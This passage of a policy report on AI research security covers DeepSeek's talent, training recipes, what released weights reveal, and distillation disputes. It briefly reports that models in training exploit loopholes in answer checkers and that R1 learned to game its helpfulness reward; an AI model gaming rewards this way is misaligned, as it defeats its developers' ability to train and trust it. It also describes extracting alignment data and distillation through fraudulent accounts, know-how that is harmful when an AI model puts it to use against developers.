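DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model unsettled markets in January 2025, lists its contributors by name. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to look up the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers, and found affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at a US institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

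Johnston and Zegart's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and 80 had some American affiliation. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. Thirteen had spent five years or more in the United States, and most of them had also returned to China.

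These figures may overstate the American connection. The 2025 study counted 15 authors with current US affiliations, including Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which are unlikely employers for people who build language models. Research catalogues sometimes merge the records of people who share a name, which would give some researchers American careers they never had and make the share who never left China too low.

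### Two readings of the same moves

Zegart and Johnston see American universities as stepping stones where researchers gain skills and contacts that they then use in China. The Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* instead describes a "capture effect", in which the United States attracts able students, benefits from their work while they train and keeps most of them afterwards. Even those who leave have spent years producing American papers and patents.

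The two sides disagree partly because they count different people. A sample drawn from the author lists of a Chinese company's papers will consist mostly of people who ended up in China, because others were much less likely to be listed. DeepSeek's author lists can show that some of its staff trained in America, but not how likely an American-trained researcher is to leave. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is better for estimating that likelihood, although it's small and consists of people who had already succeeded in the United States by 2019.

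The two sides also have different worries. One is concerned with research capacity, which depends on how many good people a country has, so keeping 87 out of 100 is an excellent result. That number is much less comforting to the side concerned with secrecy, because researchers who leave take their know-how with them, and one practised person may be enough to get another laboratory started. NCSES's *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas Remain* (2025) puts the number of Chinese graduates of 2017–19 who had left by 2023 at about 2,700, across all of science and engineering. If even a few of them had scarce know-how, the high stay rate didn't keep it in the country.

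It is harder to judge how scarce this know-how is now. When few people in China had trained a large model, a returning expert could have saved a laboratory months of work. DeepSeek and Moonshot have since trained many models and teach their own recruits. A returning researcher probably brings them less new know-how than before, but is still very valuable as a researcher.

### What restrictions can stop

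A university can turn down a visitor, decline to hire someone or keep a new member away from one project, and deemed-export rules sometimes require it to. Each of these measures cuts a link of the kind Collins mapped. They work best when only one or two laboratories have the skill and outsiders can't easily develop it. The laser met those conditions only briefly. British and French groups were no more than six months behind the Canadians on the more advanced version, so refusing all visitors would probably have delayed its spread by months at most.

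Entry restrictions don't affect people who never needed to enter the country, such as the 145 DeepSeek authors whose careers were entirely in China. The restrictions also don't prevent phone calls, which were one of the ways the laser builders learned, or take away what former students already know. A rule based on nationality also doesn't cover an American who explains the method to a friend abroad.

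The timing of a refusal also matters. Refusing a student at the start prevents the training, but the student may then join a good laboratory in China and build know-how there. Making the same person leave after a doctorate is harder to defend on security grounds, because the training is complete and the other side gets the benefit. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* reports that around 60 percent of US-trained international AI doctorates have cited visa problems as a main reason for leaving. The Trump administration has since proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas, which many foreign graduates need to take a job.

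General suspicion can push people out without a formal ban. Sheehan and Zhuang point to a run of prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. They also cite a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

The Quincy Institute concedes that broad restrictions may still slow China down, but argues that they hurt the United States more and favours tight controls on a few sensitive areas. Its case rests on incentives and past stay rates, and doesn't measure what restrictions have done to Chinese AI. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at the Singapore research school RSIS, expects well-connected researchers to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. Li says that tacit knowledge is what stops moving.

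Know-how also moves towards America. Kaiming He worked on ResNet at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, and the central idea of that network design is now part of almost every generative model. He is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind, as 凤凰网 notes. A policy that kept out researchers with his background would have protected some American know-how, but it would also have kept his expertise out of the country.

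Refusing a foreign student would protect very little of the university group's know-how, since the group will publish its paper within months. A visitor might also see unpublished results, but the group can limit access to those without turning the person away.

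## Unpublished code, data and training recipes

A research group can't restrict access to what its members remember, but most of what it leaves out of a paper also exists as files. The university group with the cheaper training method has a codebase, a filtered dataset and a long record of runs, and it plans to publish only part of each. A rival could easily rebuild some of the unpublished material, but obtaining other parts would save it months of work.

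### Code

The script the group will publish contains the change and enough surrounding code to run one experiment. The private codebase also has the programs that start jobs on the cluster, feed data to the chips, save copies of the model and restart a run after a crash. It includes the group's evaluation tools and the repository history, which records every saved edit.

Much unpublished code is worth little to a competent rival. When Liu and colleagues packaged research for AI agents, they kept only the core modules of projects whose contribution was an algorithm. These modules were often 10 to 100 times smaller than the full repository, and a coding agent could regenerate the rest when needed. For work on computer systems, such as software for distributed training, they kept the whole implementation. By that standard, a rival would gain little from most of the university group's codebase,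 but all of a company's software for coordinating thousands of chips would be valuable.

A research group's evaluation tools are more valuable than they look. They include test questions, prompts, answer-checking code and records of how much scores vary between identical runs. A rival without those records can easily mistake luck for improvement. Companies seldom share such tools. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 AI companies and found that only two, AI21 Labs and IBM, had released the code and prompts for reproducing their capability tests. Private test questions also lose their value once they leak, because a model trained on them will score well regardless of its ability.

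Research groups often publish their repository history by accident. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes, keeps old versions of files after someone deletes them. If a group publishes its working repository instead of a clean copy, readers also get the abandoned variants, the comments explaining why they failed and perhaps an old password. Publishing a clean copy prevents this, but former members usually still have the full history on their laptops.

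Liu and colleagues point out that researchers who work with a coding agent throughout a project leave a transcript of their instructions, failed attempts and design choices. They built software that turns these conversations into an organised account of the research, including dead ends, which would help a thief as much as a new student in the group. Some know-how that used to exist only in people's heads is now in a log, possibly on the servers of the company that runs the agent.

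### Data

A paper may describe its training data only as "filtered web text". This omits the list of sources, the program that removes duplicates and junk, and the mixture proportions, meaning how much of the text is code, mathematics, news and so on. Finding good proportions takes many trial runs, because including more of one kind of text means including less of another.

DeepSeek is a typical case. Its R1 model started from an earlier one, DeepSeek-V3, which the company trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text). According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, prepared for the index, the company said it had raised the share of mathematics and programming in the data but gave no percentages. It described what its filters remove, such as spam and personal information, but not how they work. The OSAI Index, a European catalogue of how open AI models are, likewise lists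 the pretraining data as undocumented apart from its size.

At roughly four bytes per token, 14.8 trillion tokens come to about 60 terabytes. Stealing that much would be slow and easy to notice, and a rival can collect most web text for itself. The list of sources, filters and proportions might fit on a few pages and would be far more useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly count new ways of cleaning and selecting data as algorithmic insights, but exclude raw datasets.

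Post-training data is much smaller than pretraining data and takes more work per example. According to Stanford CRFM, one stage of R1's training used about 800,000 examples averaging 5,000 tokens. That is about 4 billion tokens, or about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Such datasets often include human labels, which people produce by writing example answers, choosing the better of two responses or marking a response as unsafe.

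A rival can sometimes produce similar labels without stealing anything. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain how they made 66,000 comparisons to train a model that scores helpfulness. They had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair of answers four times, in random order, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. Anyone with a good model can do the same. Their 106,000 safety examples are harder to copy because the labels depend on DeepSeek's own guidelines.

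Reinforcement-learning tasks may be the most valuable data. Each one pairs a problem with a way to check the answer, such as a programming exercise with a set of tests. Guo and colleagues concluded that strong reasoning depends more on hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute than on large-scale human labelling. Reliable checkers are difficult to write because a model in training will exploit any loophole it finds. If a laboratory has spent a year fixing its checkers, a rival can't match them just by downloading more problems.

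Universities can filter public text and write their own tasks. Companies also have licensed archives, conversations with users and the money to pay thousands of labellers. They are secretive about all of these, and only IBM, among the 13 companies, named its licensed sources. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure, so some of this secrecy is probably meant more to avoid lawsuits than to keep information from rivals.

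### Training recipes

A recipe combines many choices, and DeepSeek's is a useful example because the company has published so much of it. The table draws on Guo and colleagues' account of R1 and R1-Zero, an experimental version trained with reinforcement learning alone.

| Choice | What it settles | DeepSeek's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The shape and size of the network | 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token |
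| Optimiser settings | How far each update moves the weights | A learning rate of 0.000003 |
| Schedule | How long to train, and when settings change | For R1-Zero, 10,400 steps, with the limit on answer length doubled after step 8,200 |
| Data order | What the model sees when | In R1's last stage, general requests only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps |
| Post-training stages | Which kinds of training follow pretraining | Training on worked examples, alternating with reinforcement learning |
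| Rewards | What counts as a good answer | Correctness, format and consistent language, with helpfulness and safety added at the end |

The choices in a training recipe depend on one another. DeepSeek set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, to 1 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning. It lowered the temperature to 0.7 in the second round because higher values made the model incoherent. A rival who used 1 in both rounds would get a worse model and might not realize that the temperature was the cause.

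Finding good training settings can cost as much as the final pretraining run. IBM told the index that its small Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for the search for good settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run, and $2 million for post-training and its experiments. On these figures, a rival with the finished recipe could save the $2 million spent on the search, and one that also had the processed data could save up to $6 million, though it would still have to pay for the final run. Writer, the only other company to give a total, put its model at $7–8 million, with about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for research, so not every company divides its spending as IBM did.

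The finished recipe works for one model, though, and a rival with a bigger model or different data has to adapt it. Records of failed and partial experiments help with that. Suppose the university group tried five learning rates on models of four sizes, 20 runs in all. The paper gives the best result, but the full table might also show that the method breaks down above a certain learning rate, or that the saving shrinks as models grow. Even a run that someone stopped halfway shows early signs of trouble.

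The 20 runs cost $2,000, at 50 GPU-hours each and $2 per GPU-hour. No company would steal the table to avoid that expense, but one about to spend $100 million on training would very much want to know whether the saving shrinks with size. The value of a failure record depends on the reader's next experiment, which may be much more expensive than the failed one.

DeepSeek published some of its own failures. Guo and colleagues report that scoring models based on neural networks can be exploited in long training runs, so they used fixed rules to score reasoning. They also found that the model learned to game the helpfulness score when trained on it for too many steps. R1-Zero's training took about 101,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $200,000 at the same rental price, so a warning that prevents one bad run of that length could save about that much.

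### Three exits for one recipe

A recipe can leave as code, as a document or in someone's memory, so securing the code does little good if the same settings are in a slide deck that the whole company can open. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation their main principle instead of prescribing separate protections for each type of insight. Compartmentalisation means that fewer people know the whole recipe and fewer machines hold it.

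Before publication, an engineer could have revealed the clip ratio used to train DeepSeek's R1 in one short sentence of conversation. This setting limits how strongly a single update can favour or discourage a piece of an answer. If it's too low, the model misses much of what it could learn, and if it's too high, training may become unstable. DeepSeek settled on 10. Guo and colleagues credit Zhibin Gou with proposing a large value and two other team members with helping to show that it mattered.

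Compartmentalisation would be hard for a university group. Five people who debug one another's code all need to see it, and a doctoral student has to be able to explain the whole project in a thesis. The group could still keep its run records out of folders that the whole department can open, which would take almost no effort.

### How much DeepSeek disclosed about R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights and a technical report in January 2025, and a version of the report appeared in *Nature* later that year. The central method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In training R1-Zero, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program gave each answer a reward, r, for being correct and properly formatted. Each answer then received an advantage:

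advantage = (r − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. Ignoring format, each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, which gives each correct answer an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. With this method, R1-Zero's accuracy on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

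R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in four stages:

1. It trained the base model on a few thousand readable worked examples.
2. It applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the resulting model write many answers, kept the good ones, added examples of writing and general questions, and trained on the mixture of about 800,000.
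4. It ran reinforcement learning again on all kinds of request, using scoring models for helpfulness and safety.

Even with this much published, readers can get the recipe wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes the third stage as further training of the model produced by the second. But according to DeepSeek's own description, which Stanford CRFM quotes, the company went back to the base model and trained that instead.

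The *Nature* version's supplement added computing figures. DeepSeek used about 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating training examples and 41,000 for R1, at an estimated total cost of $294,000. This estimate excludes the base model, whose final training run alone cost far more.

Most of what DeepSeek left out concerns data and code. Stanford CRFM found no training code, no list of the main data sources and no breakdown by language or subject. DeepSeek also left out who its human labellers were, what instructions they had, and how much compute it had spent on experiments. The company has released some code, including the code for running R1, but ITPro reported that it had withheld the rest and its training datasets.

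### Rebuilding the missing parts

Within days of R1's release, the AI platform Hugging Face started a project to rebuild what DeepSeek had not published. Hugging Face's *Open-R1* listed the open questions: how DeepSeek put together its reasoning datasets, which settings work best and whether they change with the type and size of model, and how a developer should trade data against compute. The current version of DeepSeek's report gives many of the settings for one very large model, which partly answers the question about settings.

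SourcePulse's *open-r1 by huggingface*, a summary of the project's page, describes three steps. The team would first have R1 generate worked examples, which was possible because anyone could download the model. It would then rebuild the reinforcement-learning process, probably with large new datasets for mathematics, reasoning and code. Finally, it would take a base model through all the stages.

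Open-R1's developers planned to finish in a few weeks, partly using a cluster of 768 Nvidia H100 chips, according to TechCrunch's *Hugging Face researchers are trying to build a more open version* (2025). They announced in late May 2025, four months after they began, that they had completed the first step. Hardware doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, since DeepSeek had used 512 chips of a related type, and 147,000 GPU-hours would take only about eight days on 768 chips.

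Those four months are only a rough measure of how much DeepSeek had held back, because a community project doesn't work at a company's pace and the team was building smaller models that other people could use. Still, the first step relied most on R1's own output, while the later steps depended more on the tasks, checkers and training code that DeepSeek had not released.

### Degrees of openness

Developers of fully open models publish the weights, the training data and the code. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, does this with its OLMo models and also releases copies saved during training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

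Open-weight releases are far more common than fully open ones. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, publish weights and a technical report but keep most of the data and training code private. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases in August 2026, and none included the information about data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Developers of closed models keep the weights private too, and often don't disclose even the model's size.

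Wan and colleagues scored each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about one flagship model from the first half of 2025. The table shows the percentage of available points earned on four topics that matter for rebuilding a model.

| Topic | IBM Granite 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Alibaba Qwen 3 | Google Gemini 2.5 | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company got its data | 100 | 17 | 17 | 33 | 8 |
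| What the data contains | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute | 100 | 44 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 100 | 75 | 75 | 0 | 0 |

Open-weight developers disclosed much more about their models than closed developers did, but little more about their data. Google even scored higher than DeepSeek on disclosing where its data came from. Across all 13 companies, the average score for disclosing what the data contained was 15 percent, and eight companies scored zero. Only IBM released code that lets outsiders train the model, and a company earns that point on the index even if the code differs from what it uses internally.

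The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the method changed and partly because some companies disclosed less. Wan and colleagues replaced or changed all but nine of the 100 questions and made several stricter. They also had to compile six of the 13 reports themselves from public information, whereas every company in the 2024 edition had submitted its own. AI21 Labs, for instance, was among the companies that disclosed less, as it reported its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

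The total score is also a poor guide to what a rival can learn. A company can earn points by publishing its usage policy or a procedure for reporting security flaws, neither of which helps anyone train a model. Anthropic had one of the higher totals among the large companies but earned at most 3 of the 34 points for data, compute and methods.

Fully open models make other developers' secrets less valuable. A newcomer can already get a complete working recipe from OLMo, so a stolen recipe is useful only if it improves on that one. The improvement may be slight for an ordinary small model, but it is probably large for the most capable models, since their developers have published so little about how they made them.

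### What universities hold

The index covers only companies, and this report has no comparable count for universities, but academic groups clearly have less to hide. Liu and colleagues describe the sharing of code and other files as widespread in AI research, though papers and code still leave gaps. Some gaps exist because the group never had the missing piece. In the forum thread *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, the organisers of OpenSeek, another open project inspired by DeepSeek, complained that academic improvements often lacked complete code, enough compute and good data.

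Donovan (2026) argues in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* that most patented or sensitive technology comes from the private sector. Donovan, who used to work on research security at the White House, wants the government to shift some of its attention from university faculty to companies. The argument is about American technology in general, but it fits AI recipes well. Universities rarely have licensed archives, records of millions of conversations or software for running thousands of chips. They have no products to collect the conversations and few machines to run the software on.

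Post-training is the most likely exception. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that post-training techniques can greatly improve a model at low cost, and a university group can start from weights that a company has already released. R1's $294,000 would be a lot for most groups, but similar work on a small model costs far less. An academic laboratory could well have a set of reinforcement-learning tasks, a clever reward function or a way of selecting data that a leading company would want. Joint projects are another exception, because a company may give its academic partners private code or data, whose security then depends on the university's servers.

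A large company could rebuild almost everything the university group has. The group's filtered dataset comes from a public collection, and an engineer could write new filters in a week or two. But the table of 20 runs could help a company judge whether the 20 percent saving is likely to hold in a large model, and it is small enough to send in an email.

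## What released model weights reveal

The university group also plans to publish its final model. Anyone can then use the model without rebuilding the method, and a rival can search the files for clues about how the group made it. Researchers have recovered some of that information, mostly from small models and with a lot of help.

### What a download contains

| File | Contents | What a reader learns |
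|---|---|---|
| Weights | Up to about a trillion numbers | How the model responds to any input |
| Configuration | The number of layers, their width and similar settings | The architecture and size |
| Tokenizer | Rules for splitting text into fragments | The vocabulary, and hints about the text behind it |
| Code (sometimes) | A program for running the model | How the parts fit together, but seldom how the developer trained them |

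The hardware needed to run a model depends largely on the size of the file. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, as Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*. Storing each weight in half a byte cuts this to about 500 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality, so the model fits on cheaper machines. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) or use its answers to train another model. The files contain nothing that prevents these uses, though the licence may forbid some of them.

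People who download a model also avoid the cost of training it. DeepSeek put the compute cost of the final training run for DeepSeek-V3, R1's base model, at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Downloaders get the model this spending produced, but not the experimental results that guided its development.

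### Why a release is permanent

A developer can take down its download page and change the licence for later versions, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers. Those copies work without a connection to the developer, so the developer can't switch them off or fix faults in them.

Popular models spread widely. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports that people downloaded Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from Hugging Face 105,029 times in May 2025, well after interest had peaked. Meta had announced in March that its Llama models had passed a billion downloads in total. These figures overstate how many people have copies, since one user may download a model many times, but a single surviving copy is enough for someone to post the model again.

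Cooper and colleagues raise the possibility that a court could find a model to be an infringing copy of books it has memorised, and order every copy of the model destroyed. A company or a large hosting site would probably have to comply, but enforcing the order against thousands of people in other countries who had downloaded it would be nearly impossible.

### Architecture and vocabulary

Once a developer releases a model, anyone can see changes to its architecture in the configuration file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. The university group, however, changed the training procedure, and its finished file has the same layout as that of any other model of that design. A rival might notice that the model is good for its size, but couldn't easily tell whether the method, better data or longer training made it so.

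The tokenizer contains subtler evidence. Most developers build one by byte-pair encoding. A program finds the two neighbouring characters that most often occur together in a sample of text and merges them into one piece. It then recounts and merges the next most common pair, tens of thousands of times. The tokenizer needs the ordered list of merges to split new text.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, showed that this order reveals the make-up of the sample. Suppose the sample contains only English and program code. One pair of characters occurs 10 times per thousand in English and 2 times in code, while another occurs 4 times in English and 12 times in code. If the program merged the first pair before the second, the English share of the sample, e, must satisfy:

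10e + 2(1 − e) ≥ 4e + 12(1 − e)

This gives e ≥ 0.625, so at least 62.5 percent of the sample was English. Every merge adds more limits like this, and together they can narrow the estimate to a very small range.

Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures. For mixtures of five languages, its typical error works out to about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 20 points for random guessing. For mixtures of five kinds of English source, such as books, web pages and academic papers, the error was about 1.3 points. They also applied the method to commercial tokenizers, and estimated that 39 percent of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English and that about 63 percent of the text used to train GPT-3.5's was code. Both models are closed, but companies often publish tokenizers so that customers can estimate their bills.

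The method needs sample text for every category, and it reveals the data used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the data used to train the model. For example, Meta copied the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's, so only the last 27,744 reflect Meta's own choices.

### Memorised text

Models can reproduce some of their training text word for word. Cooper and colleagues measured this with 200 books and 14 open-weight models. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this test every ten characters through the whole book. They counted a passage as extractable if the probability was at least 0.1 percent, far higher than chance would produce.

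Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from the collection the books came from, but it had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. When the researchers gave it the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. They could extract very little of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, from any model. As a check, they tested books published after the models were trained and found only stock phrases and well-known quotations.

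Famous books appear on the web many times, in whole or in quotation, which probably explains much of the difference. A document that occurs once among trillions of tokens is much less likely to be recoverable. The main test also starts from text the tester already has, so it is better for confirming that a known book was in the training data than for discovering an unknown one.

Post-training data is more exposed. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes getting models to produce large amounts of it, often with small changes in wording. The researchers estimated that a search for near-identical text would have missed at least nine-tenths of what they found. Training a base model on the extracted examples recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance. A company that releases weights may therefore be giving away some of its expensive post-training examples.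 For a university group, the greater risk is fine-tuning a model on a partner's private code or on patient records and then publishing the weights.

### Estimating the training data

Developers often release both a base model and a fine-tuned version. The difference between their weights shows the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model, and an outsider can look for data that would have moved it the same way.

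*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to estimate how much of each kind of data went into fine-tuning. The tests used two small, old models, BERT and GPT-2, fine-tuned on known mixtures from four text collections. The best version of the method was off by an average of 4.6 percentage points per category for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. Guessing equal shares gave an error of 15.4 points, so the GPT-2 result is only a modest improvement. The method needs the base model and labelled samples from the same source as the secret data, which a rival may not have.

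Morris and colleagues looked for a substitute for the secret fine-tuning data. They had a fine-tuned model label public text, then selected 1,000 passages that, used together for training, would move the base model towards the fine-tuned one. On a test of sorting news stories by topic, a model trained on these passages scored 80 percent, compared with 66 percent for randomly chosen passages and 88 percent for the real data. The selected passages closed about 64 percent of the gap between random passages and the real data on this test, but only 41 and 33 percent on two others.

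The selected passages resembled the real data only slightly more than random passages did. Their vocabulary overlapped with it by 85.0 percent, compared with 82.3 percent for random passages. A rival could use this method to get some of the benefit of a dataset while learning very little about what was in it. Morris and colleagues assumed that the outsider knew the optimiser and the number of training steps, and they tested only small models.

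Other researchers train one neural network to interpret the weights of another. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) reports 25 percent lower error than earlier methods in estimating the mix of training text, and half their error in identifying which weights fine-tuning had changed. It examined small models built for the purpose. Claims that an ordinary language model can interpret weights call for more caution. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that a language model may name the right dataset from its knowledge of popular public ones rather than by interpreting the weights.

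### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning for a single purpose leaves clearer evidence. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models, each trained for one odd purpose, such as repeating false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on ordinary web text and compared the two models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input.

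An AI agent with access to this comparison identified the broad purpose of 91 percent of the models, compared with 39 percent for an agent that lacked it but could put 50 prompts to the models. The first agent got most of the details right for 30 percent of the models, and the second for 1 percent.

The traces largely disappeared when the training data included an equal amount of unrelated text, and broad chat training left little or no trace. The method would therefore reveal little about varied post-training like DeepSeek's. It could work much better on a university model fine-tuned for one confidential application.

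### What stays hidden

A model's weights are too small to hold most of its pretraining data. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each, and DeepSeek trained them on roughly 60 terabytes of text. The weights contain no trace of text that DeepSeek's filters rejected, because the model was never trained on it.

The final weights also contain no record of the order of the data, the settings at each stage or the runs that failed. Developers rarely release intermediate versions of their models, so Huang and colleagues had to make substitutes by blending the base and fine-tuned weights. Outsiders know from DeepSeek's own account that it lowered the sampling temperature in R1's second round of reinforcement learning, and no current method would let them work this out from the weights.

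Much of the engineering is missing for a simpler reason, which is that software for coordinating thousands of chips isn't part of the model.

### Distillation

A rival may be able to reproduce a model's abilities without knowing how it was trained. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. For instance, the teacher might solve 100,000 mathematics problems, and the student would then learn to predict its written solutions.

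Distillation is routine. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that Google distils its larger Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and that academics commonly distil companies' models in their research. Developers training a student model from an open-weight teacher can generate as many outputs as their hardware allows and see the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. They have to buy access to a closed model, and usually see only the text it generates.

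How much the student model learns varies a lot. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model on solutions from three commercial models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3 percent, so the written reasoning accounted for most of the gain. On the harder MATH test, the student scored only 12 to 16 percent, compared with 11 percent after training on questions and answers alone.

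The teacher and the student needn't be related. *ActionOPD* (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and one of Alibaba's Qwen models to teach smaller Qwen models to act as agents. The students improved by an average of 3.3 to 6.9 percentage points across four benchmarks they weren't trained on. They did better with DeepSeek's model, the stronger teacher.

A student model's size matters too, though the evidence is mixed. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) used a teacher that called a model several times for each problem. A student with 1.7 billion weights never matched the teacher under any training settings the researchers tried, but one with 4 billion outperformed it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found almost the reverse with a different method. On olympiad mathematics, the smallest student gained 4.3 points, a 4-billion-weight student gained nothing and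 an 8-billion-weight student lost a point. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), distillation improved most students but left them worse than before on some tasks.

Distillation can clearly transfer useful skills, especially to a weak student learning a well-defined task. These experiments are far too small to show how much of a leading model's general ability a company could copy this way. The student's developers don't learn how to build the teacher's successor, so they have to do their own research or wait for the next model and copy that.

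### The disputes over Chinese models

The dispute over distillation began with DeepSeek. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly connected with the company taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. After DeepSeek released R1, the White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In July, the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to make its Kimi K3 model, as Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Researchers quickly objected that there was no evidence, and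 some pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*. Those innovations don't rule out distillation, because a company can invent new methods and also distil a competitor's model.

In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Z.ai, of industrial-scale distillation. CyberScoop quotes their claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy for developing AI. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports a further accusation against Moonshot at the end of the month. China's commerce ministry called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

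The largest published figure is Anthropic's count of more than 151 million exchanges that it linked to Alibaba between May and July 2026. That is nearly 190 times the number of examples DeepSeek used in one stage of R1's training, which was about 800,000. Training on even a small share of the exchanges could have made a real difference, but the count doesn't show how many were used or how much the resulting models improved. EconoTimes notes that none of the disclosures measures distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole, so the published figures don't support the claim that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy.

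The developer of a closed model can add safeguards against distillation. Anthropic said in October that, according to early results, its new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this because it doesn't see what people do with their copies. If the accusations are correct, Chinese models have already gained some abilities from closed American models, and anyone who downloads the Chinese models can pass those abilities on to others.

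### Open-weight models now

The most capable open-weight models now come mainly from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Z.ai, which has also released open models, is close behind the American leaders in at least one sensitive area. According to Ruberry, Anthropic warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Anthropic's Claude Mythos at hacking.

Western companies have released many open-weight models too, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists three Western families, Pythia, SmolLM and Ai2's OLMo, as the most open available. Pythia's developers even published the training data in the order it was used.

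Chinese researchers also publish training recipes. One example is YuLan-Mini, from Renmin University in Beijing. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small model trained on consumer graphics cards for under $5,090. It lists YuLan-Mini, SmolLM3 and AMD's Instella as models that match or beat several open-weight models of similar size on some tests. These three models have roughly 3 billion weights or fewer, so they offer little guidance on training the largest models.

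### What is left to protect

Once weights are public, a university gains nothing by restricting access to the same model on its own servers. It can still protect what outsiders can't recover from the files, including most of the data, the records of failed runs and any model it hasn't released. Intermediate versions may also be worth keeping private, perhaps more because others could continue training from them than because of the clues they contain. In Huang and colleagues' small tests, real intermediate versions gave no better estimates of the data mixture than invented ones.

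The university group would lose little by releasing its model. The weights are unlikely to reveal the change that saves 20 percent of the compute, and the paper explains that change anyway. But the group needs to check its filtered dataset for confidential material before uploading the weights, because it can't remove anything from them afterwards.

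## Access to computing power

A rival can read the university group's paper and download its model, but still needs chips to train anything with the new method. Computing power is the only part of the project that nobody can copy, which makes it the easiest to ration.

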